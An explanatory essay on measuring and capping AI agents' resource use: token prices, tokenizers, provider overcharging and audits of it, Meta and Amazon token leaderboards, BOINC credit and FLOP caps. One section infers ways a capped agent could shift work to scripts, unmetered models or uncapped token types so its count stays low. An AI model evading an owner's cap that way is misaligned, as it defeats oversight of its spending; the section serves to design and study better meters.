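Even with a fixed tokenizer, the price of a token varies within one model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million Opus 4.7 tokens at $0.50 if the model reads them from the cache, $5 as ordinary input and $25 as output. Storing input in the cache costs $6.25 or $10 per million tokens, depending on how long it stays there. These differences have a basis in computing. A model can process many input tokens at once, but it writes output one token at a time. Reading from the cache skips most of the input processing.

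If the agent in the earlier sketch, which read 8 million tokens to write 1 million, did all its reading from the cache, the reading would cost $4 and the writing $25 at Opus 4.7's prices, excluding the charge for storage. Reading would account for 89% of the tokens but 14% of the cost. A single cap on total tokens would mostly limit the cheaper reading, so an owner who cares about cost would do better to cap output separately.

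The computation per token differs more between models, because it grows with the number of active parameters. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but its *Models overview* lists input prices from $0.10 per million tokens for Haiku 5.5 to $8 for Fable 5.2. This 80-fold difference reflects commercial decisions as well as computation. The price per token can also vary within one model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price five times as high for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

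A stronger model may also accomplish more per token. Jellyfish cites Tunguz's figure that Opus 4.5 needed 76% fewer tokens than Sonnet for the same result. Opus cost $5 per million input tokens and Sonnet $3, so the job cost 0.24 × 5/3, or 40%, as much on Opus as on Sonnet. A token cap just large enough for Sonnet would have been much larger than Opus needed.

The change in token count also depends on the language. The Chinese text of the Declaration took 42% more tokens than the English with the old tokenizer, but it takes less than 1% more with the new one, because the English count rose while the Chinese count barely changed. The Spanish text took 52% more tokens than the English before and takes 42% more now.

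### Counting bytes or using a reference tokenizer

One remedy is to count bytes. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, always uses the same number of bytes for a given character, so anyone can recount a text years later and get the same total. The new tokenizer in April 2026 would not have changed how much text a byte cap allows. An agent also can't lower the total by splitting a message into parts.

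However, byte counts don't reflect some changes in the amount of computing. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 35% more tokens, a model of the same size does about 35% more arithmetic, but the byte count stays the same. A byte cap is therefore better for limiting how much text an agent handles than for limiting how much computing it uses. Byte counts also depend on the language, since an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Chinese or Tamil character takes three.

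OpenRouter's own count, a variation on this idea, treats every four characters from the basic English set as one token and every other character as one token each. The rule is simple and stable enough to reveal Anthropic's change, but it gives "é" four times the weight of "e". An agent under a cap based on this count could reduce its total by leaving out accents, without saving a corresponding amount of computing.

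The owner could instead recount every model's text with one published tokenizer, such as the one in OpenAI's open-source library tiktoken. Some tokenizers split Tamil into far more tokens than others do, so the owner's choice of tokenizer would affect how much a Tamil speaker's agent may do. The owner would also have to keep using the same version. Willison's counting tool ttok used GPT-4's tokenizer by default until he switched it to a newer one, and anyone who relied on the default would have seen their counts change after the update.

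Recounting also requires the text, which the owner doesn't always have. Fable 5, for example, returns at most a summary of its reasoning. For the hidden part, the owner has only the provider's own token count. The owner could convert that count using the ratio for the visible text, but hidden reasoning may contain a different mix of prose, code and symbols.

Images cause a larger error. Willison tested a 3.7-megabyte screenshot, which would come to about 925,000 tokens at four bytes each. The actual count was 4,744 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 1,578 with Opus 4.6. The newer model's count was three times as high because it accepts images at a higher resolution, and a small image gave almost the same count on both (314 and 310). Summerville excluded images and other media from the OpenRouter comparison. An owner could count pixels for images and bytes for text, but would then need either two caps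 or an exchange rate between them.

### Using tokens to stop an agent

Despite these problems, tokens have a practical advantage for capping an agent. Anthropic returns a token count with every response and offers a way to estimate the input tokens beforehand. The owner's software can add up the counts and refuse any call that would push the total over the cap, so it can stop a loop after a few steps.

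The owner can also limit the output of each request. On Fable 5.2, this limit includes reasoning tokens whose text the owner never sees. If the limit is too low, the model may use all of it on reasoning and stop before it writes any answer. The owner still pays for those tokens, but the limit caps the cost of the request. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic also introduced task budgets, which help the model ration its tokens over a longer run.

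A token count leaves out work that happens outside the model, so Anthropic charges separately for web searches ($10 per 1,000) and, in some cases, for the time code runs on its servers. A token cap does not directly limit either charge.

The Tokenomics Foundation formed in August 2026 to set standards for measuring the cost of AI, but its executive director, JR Storment, doesn't expect a common token because every model treats tokens differently. In IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing*, he recommends measuring what the AI achieved for the business, such as more revenue or greater use of a product, instead of counting tokens.

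That is good advice for deciding whether an agent was worth its cost, since a large token count can come from useful work or from a loop. It is much less useful for a cap, because the owner has to decide now whether to allow the agent's next call, and the revenue from a new software feature may take months to appear. O'Brien, whose article on AI costs the publisher O'Reilly reprinted, takes a position that fits caps better. He wants companies to judge spending by the total cost of getting a job done, but he would still count tokens, and he regards the tokens of different models as different currencies. For a cap, that means setting a separate allowance for each model and checking it again whenever the model changes.

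## Misreported and padded token counts

A token cap depends on an accurate count, but the count usually comes from a provider that earns more when it is higher. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a provider could report many more tokens than its model used without customers being able to tell, although none of it shows that a provider has done so.

A count can also be accurate but padded, as it was when employees at Meta and Amazon competed on token leaderboards in spring 2026.

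### Why customers cannot check a provider's count

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why providers hide the reasoning that customers pay for. The reasoning is long and full of false starts, so it would overwhelm many users. Competitors could use it to copy the model, and attackers to get around the model's safeguards. Hiding it also lets the provider change how the service works without changing what the customer sees.

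Sun and colleagues measured the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. For every token of its answer, o3 wrote about 25 reasoning tokens and o1 wrote about 39. Customers of either model therefore saw less than 4% of the output they paid for.

The number of hidden reasoning tokens is hard to estimate from the question and the answer. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 would use. On each of four sets of tasks, fewer than 30% of the predictions came within 25% of the true number. Larger networks might do better, but the number can vary even when a user sends the same prompt twice.

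Token counts for visible text are also hard to check, because a model can write the same word using different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus". The model might write the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would read the same word either way. The customer could run the answer through the right tokenizer to find the standard split, but a mismatch wouldn't prove the provider wrong, because the model may have used a different split.

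If nobody checks, the provider can report as many as one token per character. OpenAI's rule of thumb is about four characters per token for English text, so this would roughly quadruple the count.

Services that coordinate several agents give the customer even less information for checking reported usage. Sun and colleagues point out that the provider could overstate the number of calls to models and tools, or have its agents make calls and exchange messages that the task doesn't need. In the second case, the count would be accurate because the model processed the tokens, but the customer would pay for useless work.

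### Overcharging for visible text

One possible safeguard is to require the provider to disclose the probability the model gave each token it reports. An unlikely split such as "Da", "ma", "s", "cus" would then look suspicious. In a May 2025 paper, Velasco and colleagues investigated whether a provider could still overcharge under this rule.

They considered services that use top-p sampling, a common method in which the model samples each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, for instance, this excludes the least likely tokens, which together have a probability of at most 10%. A customer who found a reported token outside the set would know that the report was false.

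Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider only needs a split that is longer than the true one. The researchers wrote a simple search for such splits and tested it on models' answers to 600 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the search could add up to 11.2% to the bill at p = 0.99, 1.8% at p = 0.95 and 0.28% at p = 0.90. The gain shrinks as p falls because fewer alternative tokens make the shortlist. The extra revenue would still exceed the cost of running the search.

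These figures may not apply to most agents. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 1.3. They report that the search is worthwhile at temperatures above 1, which are common in creative writing. An agent that writes code may well run at a lower temperature, where unusual splits are less plausible.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, the price must depend only on the text. Since any text can be split into single characters, a price that is the sum of the token prices must also equal the sum of the character prices. If every character has the same price, the bill depends only on the length of the text.

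A provider could switch from charging by the token to charging by the character without changing its average revenue. If it charges $25 per million tokens and its customers' text averages four characters per token, it would charge $6.25 per million characters. Its profit would then vary from one answer to the next, because some text takes more tokens per character and costs more to produce. Charging by the character also wouldn't prevent a provider from misreporting or padding hidden reasoning.

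### An audit based on the model's probabilities

In October 2025, three of the same researchers proposed a way for an independent auditor to catch a provider that inflates its token counts (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*). The method assumes that the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, it uses the probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, then subtracts the estimate from the number reported. The difference, E, should average zero if the provider is honest.

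The auditor combines the evidence in a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + λE, where λ is a small positive number that sets how strongly each answer counts. It flags the provider if the score passes 20. An honest provider's score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 1 in 20. If λ is 0.02 and a provider overreports every answer by 3 tokens, its score grows by 6% with each answer and passes 20 at the 52nd.

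In experiments with several open models, the audit detected misreporting within about 70 answers. Smaller exaggerations take longer to detect, but they cost customers less.

The main obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can get them from an open model by downloading and running it, but the provider of a closed model would have to grant access. Velasco and colleagues think regulation could require this. They cite the EU's AI Act, which gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient.

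### Audits that depend on the provider's evidence

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested this audit and two others against a provider that tries to cheat. The other two, CoIn and PALACE, are designed for hidden reasoning. In CoIn, the provider commits to a record of the reasoning in a way that prevents later changes, and the auditor checks samples from it. PALACE predicts how long the reasoning should have been and flags reports that are far from the prediction. All three audits missed large overstatements:

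| Audit | What the provider supplies | What the auditor checks | Undetected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | a record of the hidden reasoning | whether sampled parts make sense together and relate to the answer | 1,469% |
| PALACE | the answer, and data for training the auditor's predictor | whether the reported length is close to the prediction | 247% |
| Statistical audit of October 2025 | token counts for reasoning the customer can read | whether the counts are consistent over many answers | 50.85% |

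The most effective of eight approaches that Hoque and colleagues tried against CoIn achieved an average inflation of 1,469%, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of $1,569. The least effective still reached 537%. The figure for PALACE is also high, because it requires the provider to have supplied misleading training data. An approach that left the training data alone raised the predicted length by about 30%.

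The two studies of the statistical audit reached different results because they made different assumptions about the provider. Velasco and colleagues, who found that the audit needs only about 70 answers, tested it on ways of misreporting from their previous paper. Hoque and colleagues assumed a provider that knows how the audit works and can try out its reports in advance. Such a provider could overstate the total over 1,000 answers by 50.85% without the audit flagging it.

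All three audits share a weakness. The auditor relies on evidence from the company it is auditing, and it checks for something that normally accompanies an honest count, such as a sensible record or a plausible length, instead of counting the tokens the model produced. More openness doesn't solve this by itself, since the statistical audit failed even though the reasoning was visible.

Hoque and colleagues discuss several ways to obtain evidence that the provider doesn't control:

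- Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with. It could count the tokens and sign a receipt. This would settle the count for visible text, but for hidden reasoning the hardware would also have to confirm that the model really produced the tokens, or the provider could hand it made-up text to count.
- A cryptographic proof could show that the reported tokens came from the model's actual computation, without revealing the model.
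- A third party could run the request again and compare the results. It would need access to the model and a way to allow for random variation between runs.

They did not build any of these, and they say the cost of using trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs at scale is an open question. Trusted hardware also requires customers to trust its manufacturer. A cheaper measure is to have the auditor choose its test only after the provider has submitted its evidence. In one experiment with CoIn, this cut the share of false evidence that passed the test from 73% to at most 28%. That would discourage some cheating but could not guarantee a correct bill.

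An inflated token count makes an agent's cap stricter. If a provider overstated tokens by 50.85%, a cap of 1 million would stop the agent after about 663,000 real tokens. The owner would pay too much and get less work, but the agent would not exceed the intended limit. However, the owner might respond by raising the cap. If the owner then switched to a provider that counted accurately, the agent could use more than the owner had meant to allow.

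### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that it listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, total usage passed 60 trillion tokens, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. Ege Erdil estimates that an agent running around the clock uses 700 million tokens a week, so the top user's total was about what 94 such agents would use in the same period.

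Munis estimated that the top user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, which was the price of ordinary input for Claude Opus 4.6. The cost would have been about $140,000 if every token had been input read from the cache, at $0.50 per million, and about $7 million if every token had been output, at $25 per million. The leaderboard's total therefore gives only a rough idea of the expense.

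Employees had some reason to care about their position. Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and had changed its performance reviews to offer large bonuses to the highest performers. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some left agents running for hours. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a newsletter item that draws on other outlets, mentions reports of agents making meaningless code changes and of transcription bots that served to raise token counts. It also quotes a Meta employee who called the energy use "tragic".

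The leaderboard disappeared two days after The Information reported on it in April. According to a notice on the page, it was removed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had decided to remove it without a request from the company. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and who, Bosworth said, was five to ten times more productive. But Bosworth wrote in a memo to staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reported that Meta expected internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and planned to introduce token budgets in 2027.

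Amazon called its leaderboard KiroRank, after its Kiro developer platform. Some employees raised their totals with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. One told the Financial Times there was "so much pressure to use these tools", and another, whom Tom's Hardware quotes from the same report, spoke of "perverse incentives". Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers said the employee wasn't using AI enough.

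Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a beta version that only some employees used. The official announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons for closing it were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, seemed to acknowledge part of this when he told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reported that Amazon had begun to track "normalized deployments" instead, a measure meant to capture useful code written with AI.

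Amazon went further in engineering guidelines published on 27 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, the guidelines describe token consumption, AI adoption rates, and numbers of code changes and reviews as "deeply flawed" measures when separated from results. Managers may still look at these figures "with care and judgment". The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* reported that Amazon had not capped its employees' token use.

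Much of the evidence for padding comes from a few employees who spoke to journalists. None of these reports estimates how much of the total was padding, and some of the heaviest users may have done valuable work. But the accounts from the two companies are similar, and executives at both told staff not to use AI for its own sake. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) connects the episode to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

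An audit would have found nothing wrong with these counts. A cap on each employee's usage would have limited the waste, but it would not have shown which of the remaining tokens were useful.

### How a capped agent's work could go uncounted

Unlike dishonest providers and employees on a leaderboard, an agent under a cap benefits from a low count.

People have already responded to token budgets by moving work to tools the budgets don't cover. The research firm SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 corporate customers, most of which had introduced AI budgets, with limits ranging from $250 to about $2,000 a month per employee. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, some workers did their early drafting in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it didn't count against their budget, and saved Claude or OpenAI's Codex for harder tasks. This reduced their use of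 the metered services without necessarily reducing their total use of AI.

An agent could do something similar in at least three ways. These are inferences from how token meters work, not observations of agents.

An agent could lower its token count by moving work into code. Suppose it has to find errors in 10,000 records of 200 tokens each. Reading them all would take 2 million tokens, but writing a script to check them might take 500. If the owner wants to save money, the agent should do this, because ordinary code can check records far more cheaply than a language model can. But the token count would be the same whether the script ran for a second or a week. The script could also send the records to another language model through an account that the meter doesn't cover. To limit this, the owner would have to meter the machines that run the agent's code and control which outside services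 the code can reach.

If the cap covers only output, the agent could shift work to input. For example, it could ask many short questions about a long file instead of taking notes on it once. A hundred calls that each read 200,000 tokens and write 100 would use 10,000 output tokens and 20 million input tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's ordinary prices, the output would cost $0.25 and the input $100. Caching could cut the input cost to a little over $10, still about 40 times the output cost. A separate cap on input would prevent this.

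An agent that can choose its own model could also switch to a larger one. Writing a million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on a model with 8 billion active parameters and 8 × 10¹⁷ on one with 400 billion, fifty times as many. If the larger model finished the job in a quarter of the tokens, the token count would fall by 75% while the job used 12.5 times as many FLOPs. The owner can prevent this by not letting the agent change models or by giving each model its own allowance.

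An agent can keep its token count misleadingly low without intending to deceive anyone. If its training rewards it for finishing tasks within a token budget, it may learn habits that keep the count low. These could include moving work to a tool, a model or a kind of token that the cap leaves out, if it has access to one.

Audits of providers would not reveal the problem, because the provider's count would be correct for the tokens it covers and the statistical audit tests only for counts that are too high.

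It is unclear whether any study has measured how much work an agent moves elsewhere when its tokens are capped. The research on misreported tokens concerns providers. The closest evidence on agents comes from Lamb and colleagues, who capped steps rather than tokens and found that agents fitted more API calls into each step when they had fewer steps. To measure the effect of a token cap, researchers could run the same tasks with and without it and separately record input tokens, the running time of the agent's code and the models it used. If the capped agent used fewer tokens and these other quantities did not rise, it would have become more efficient. If they rose, at least some of the apparent reduction would be work that the token meter had missed.

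## Counting operations: the credit system of BOINC volunteer computing

Volunteers who lend their home computers to scientific projects benefit from a high count, as do providers that count their own tokens. Each volunteer's computer reports how much work it did and earns the volunteer credit, which is meant to estimate the number of floating-point operations it performed. Many of these projects use BOINC, free software that sends out jobs and collects the results. David Anderson of the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2002, and it took over the running of SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of other civilisations. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports that about 700,000 devices were taking part in such projects.

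### A unit tied to a reference machine

BOINC's developers chose a fixed number of floating-point operations as the unit of credit and called it a Cobblestone, after their colleague Jeff Cobb, as Anderson (2022) recalls in *A brief history of BOINC*. Counting hours would not have worked, because volunteers' devices differ too much in speed. Anderson notes that a job that takes one device five minutes could take another a week. Credit by the hour would give the slower device about 2,000 times as much for the same work. Counting jobs would not have worked either, because jobs vary in size.

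One Cobblestone is the work that a reference machine does in a hundredth of a day, or 864 seconds. The reference machine scores 1,000 on each of two standard speed tests, Whetstone for floating-point arithmetic and Dhrystone for other kinds of processing. A Whetstone score of 1,000 means a billion floating-point operations a second, so a Cobblestone comes to 864 billion FLOPs. Anderson's 2019 paper gives a full day instead of a hundredth, which would make the unit 100 times as large. However, GridRepublic's *GFlops, G-hours, and CPU hours* also gives a hundredth of a day, and so does *How is claimed credit determined?*, a discussion among volunteers that sets out the original formula:

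claimed credit = (Whetstone score + Dhrystone score) × processor seconds ÷ 1,728,000

A machine that scores 2,000 on each test and finishes a job in 10 hours (36,000 seconds) claims 4,000 × 36,000 ÷ 1,728,000, or about 83 credits. A machine with half those scores should take 20 hours and claim the same amount.

The two claims match only if the tests predict how fast each machine runs the scientific program. BOINC multiplied time by a speed measured on a different program instead of counting the scientific program's operations. The *FAQ* of GPUGRID, a project that uses graphics chips for science, points out that this ignores how the application actually performs.

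### Inflated claims and replication

A volunteer could get undeserved credit by sending back a made-up result, or by doing the job and claiming too much for it. BOINC is open source and the volunteer's own machine ran the speed tests, so a skilled volunteer could have changed the software to report higher scores. Doubling both scores would double the claim. It is unclear how often volunteers did this, but they had a motive. Anderson's *BOINC* (2004), the first paper on the system, reports that SETI@home's participants were highly motivated by credit and particularly interested in their leaderboard rank.

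BOINC's main defence was replication. The server sends the same job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. In the original system, every volunteer with a correct result then received the same credit, either the average of their claims or the lowest claim, depending on the project. Suppose an honest volunteer claims 80 credits and a dishonest one claims 800 for the same job. Both receive 80 if the project grants the lowest claim but 440 if it grants the average, so the dishonest volunteer still gains under averaging.

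Comparing results does not expose every fake. If a job tests whether a number is prime, the answer is nearly always no, and a volunteer could send back "no" without doing any work. Anderson's remedy is to have the program also report intermediate values from the calculation. A volunteer might also collect both copies of a job and return the same false result twice, so BOINC sends each user at most one copy of each job.

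Replication at least halves the science a given set of computers can do. BOINC later added adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many correct results in a row a machine has returned for a particular program. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates that machine's jobs less and less often. This saves computing, but when only one machine runs a job, the server has no second credit claim to compare with the first. A correct result doesn't fill that gap, because it shows that the machine did the job but not how many operations the job took.

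### GPUs and optimised programs

The original formula could also give different credit for the same job when nobody cheated. Anderson defines a program's efficiency as the speed it achieves divided by the processor's peak speed, and reports that it can differ by a factor of two between ordinary processors running the same program. The problem is worse for graphics processors (GPUs), whose efficiency is usually much lower and varies more. Suppose a program reaches 50% of peak speed on an ordinary processor and 10% on a GPU. If credit were proportional to time multiplied by peak speed, the GPU's owner would receive five times as much for the same job.

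BOINC also let volunteers write their own versions of a project's program, and some wrote much faster ones for SETI@home. Under the original formula, a program that finished in half the time claimed half the credit. If the project granted the lowest claim, the owner of the other computer running the same job also lost half.

Some projects replaced the formula with a fixed amount of credit per job. In August 2006, Rosetta@home was introducing a set credit for each protein model that a volunteer's machine computed, according to *New Crediting system* (2006), a discussion on its message board. A project can set such an amount by timing the job on a machine whose benchmark score it knows. Fixed credit is harder to inflate because it doesn't depend on the volunteer's own benchmark score or processor time, but it requires jobs of predictable size. In *CreditNew based on CPU time* (2021), a developers'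 discussion, one contributor explained that his program for factoring numbers could take a minute or several hours, and that the same job could take a completely different time on a second computer.

For such programs, BOINC introduced an adaptive formula. It starts with the job's running time multiplied by the peak speed of the processors it used. The server then adjusts this figure in two steps:

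- It compares the average figure for the version of the program with that of the most efficient version. If the GPU version averages ten times as much as the ordinary one, the server divides by ten.
- It compares the average for the individual machine with the average for everyone using the same version. If the machine's average is 1.5 times as high, the server divides by 1.5.

Anderson describes these ratios as multipliers, but they even out the credit only if the server divides by them. When several machines run the same job, BOINC gives each one a weighted average of their claims, which limits the effect of an outlier.

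The adaptive formula makes credit more comparable between machines but less comparable over time, because the most efficient version sets the credit level for all the others. The table compares the three methods in a case where a project releases a new version that does the same job in half the time on the same processor and becomes the most efficient version.

| Method | Credit for the job | Credit per hour |
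|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score times processor time | halves with the new version | stays the same |
| Fixed amount per job | stays the same | doubles with the new version |
| Adaptive formula | halves with both versions | stays the same with the new version, halves with the old |

None of these methods is right in every case, because a program can become faster either by needing fewer operations or by doing the same operations with less waiting. A count of operations should fall in the first case and stay the same in the second, but time and peak speed can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

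Projects also differed in how much credit they granted. A volunteer whose project used the adaptive formula reported in *questions regarding credits* (2011) that the same machine had earned ten times as much credit at another project. On the developers' mailing list, a contributor named Martin suggested keeping a modern reference machine in the laboratory and calibrating it against the old one, so that the unit would keep its meaning as hardware improved.

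Credit later gained monetary value when volunteers created Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards work done through BOINC. An inflated claim could then earn a volunteer money as well as a higher rank.

BOINC also caps the number of FLOPs a job can use. The scientist who submits a job estimates how many it needs and sets a maximum, and BOINC aborts the job if it exceeds that maximum, because the program may be stuck in a loop. A rough count is enough for this. If a normal job takes 10¹⁵ FLOPs and the maximum is 10¹⁶, a count that is off by a factor of two will rarely stop a healthy job and will still stop a loop eventually. A rough count would also be enough for a cap meant only to catch an AI agent in a loop.

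### Two ways to count an AI model's operations

Anyone metering an AI agent in FLOPs can calculate the count from the model's architecture, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, plus some for attention. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses this method to get about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for a 750-token query to a model with 500 billion parameters. The method requires the model's size but no access to the hardware.

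The alternative is to multiply chip time by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, it would do 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At 40% utilisation, which is typical for training a large model, it would do 7.5 × 10¹⁹, and at the 10% that Epoch AI assumes for everyday service, it would do 1.9 × 10¹⁹.

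BOINC had the same difficulty with efficiency, and it is hard to avoid. Engineers often calculate utilisation by counting operations from the architecture and dividing by the number the chip could have done at its peak. If an agent's owner uses a utilisation figure calculated this way for the same run, the second method only repeats the first. To get an independent count, the owner would have to read the chip's performance counters, which requires access to the machine.

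Even the peak speed depends on which part of the chip is used. Bornstein and Bedi give the speed of the general-purpose circuits in Nvidia's H100, 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The chip's tensor cores, which handle the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a language model's computation, can do about 1,000 trillion. The query would take 12 seconds at half the lower speed (Bornstein and Bedi write 3, which does not fit their own figures) and 1.6 seconds at half the higher speed. An owner who converted chip time into FLOPs using the wrong peak would be off by a factor of about seven.

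### What counts as an operation

Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less hardware. Like the H100, Nvidia's later B200 chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and it roughly doubles its speed again on 4-bit numbers. If arithmetic limits the speed, a cap of 10¹⁷ FLOPs therefore allows an agent about four times as much time on a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic as in 4-bit. A provider that switched the model from 16-bit to 4-bit would cut the hardware needed for each answer without changing the FLOP count.

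One remedy is to weight each operation by its number of bits. Each 8-bit operation would then count half as much as a 16-bit one, so a second of either on the same chip would give the same total. The owner would still have to know how many bits the chip used in its arithmetic. Some systems store a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory, then convert them to 16 bits before calculating, so the operations of a "4-bit model" may have to be counted as 16-bit.

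Some chips can also run a model in whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations would miss. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by counting operations of any type. Missing these operations matters more for an agent that can run other programs. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, consists mostly of hashing, which uses whole-number arithmetic. *PNPCoin* (2022), a proposal to use Bitcoin's computers for science, treats one hash as equivalent to 20 FLOPs but notes that the figure could be 20,000 on a modern processor, and that no rigorous comparison is possible. A meter that counted only floating-point operations could therefore miss most of an agent's mining, and converting hashes into FLOPs could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

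Another question is whether to count operations that a chip skips or wastes. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers may advertise a peak speed that includes the skipped ones. Wasted operations are common too. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model checks four guesses and rejects one, it does the arithmetic for all four, but only three reach the answer.

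It makes sense for a resource cap to count every operation the chip performs, including wasted ones, but not those it skips. A comparison of two agents' methods may be fairer if it counts only the operations each method requires, because the waste depends on the provider's software. The difference is less important for training large models, the setting Heim and Koessler discuss. They acknowledge that no standard counting method exists, but argue that the details aren't critical because the computing used for training grows about fourfold each year. An agent's budget has no such margin. If one provider counts rejected guesses and another doesn't, the same cap allows different amounts of work.

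A customer of a closed model can only estimate the count, because providers usually don't disclose the model's size, the number format, the rejected guesses or the time on the chip. If the customer thinks the model has between 50 and 200 billion active parameters, the estimate for a million output tokens ranges from 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The provider could report the count with each answer but has a reason not to, since customers could then roughly work out the model's size by dividing the FLOPs by twice the number of tokens.

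### The case for operations

The best argument for FLOPs is that price changes don't affect how much computation a cap allows. When Nebius raised its H100 price in October 2026, a $100 cap went from covering 26 hours to 22. A cap in FLOPs would have allowed the same computation before and after. Unlike a token cap, a FLOP cap also applies across models with different tokenizers.

Heim and Koessler make a broader case for counting operations, though they write about regulation, not agents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable measure for such a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins and calculate it with little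 effort. Outside parties, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning confidential details about the model. Developers also can't easily evade the filter, because training with less compute generally produces a less capable model.

Some of these advantages also apply to an agent that runs an open model on rented chips. Its owner can estimate the FLOPs for a step in advance, and the cloud company can check the total against chip time. Evasion is easier than in training because an agent can send work to an outside service whose operations the owner's meter does not count.

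The practical effect of a limit can change even when its unit stays constant. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and that cheaper chips let more developers reach a fixed threshold. An agent under a fixed FLOP cap could likewise accomplish more each year. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should trigger closer examination but should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. An agent's owner could similarly use a FLOP cap to trigger a review of what the agent is doing.

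### Tradable FLOP allowances

In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi proposed that governments limit the computing that AI companies use to serve their customers, through a cap-and-trade system like those for carbon emissions. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They would exempt training because they think limiting it would harm research.

Each year, a regulator would give every large AI company free allowances equal to O × B × C. O is the company's output in FLOPs, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that can, for example, favour companies with clean electricity. A company could perform A/E FLOPs, where A is its allowances and E is its own power use per FLOP. Suppose a company has an output of 100 units, and B and C are both 1. If it uses 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, its 100 allowances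 cover 125 units of computing. It could use the extra 25, save them for a later year or sell them. A company that exceeded its allowances would pay a heavy penalty.

The allowances therefore limit energy more directly than they limit operations. Bornstein and Bedi state efficiency in watts per FLOP, but a watt is a rate of energy use, so the calculation works only if an allowance represents an amount of energy over the year.

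To predict the effect, they model a company that chooses how many FLOPs, x, to use in a year. More computing improves its models, with diminishing returns, and each FLOP costs a fixed amount a. The company maximises −x⁻ᵏ − ax, where k sets how quickly the returns diminish. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With trading, the company can sell unused FLOPs at a fixed price b each. Using a FLOP now costs a in expenses and b in lost sales, so the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, trading cuts the company's use from 10 units to about 7.1. If its allowance is 10, it sells the remaining 2.9. It still uses 7.1 if its allowance is 5, but has to buy 2.1.

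Bornstein and Bedi describe the reduction as proven, but the proof assumes that allowances have a fixed price above zero. In a real market, the price would depend on how many the regulator issued. If companies received more than they wanted to use, the price would fall towards zero and the reduction would disappear. The model also covers a single year, so it leaves out the incentive to use more FLOPs now to earn more allowances later, which exists because a company's allowances depend on its past output.

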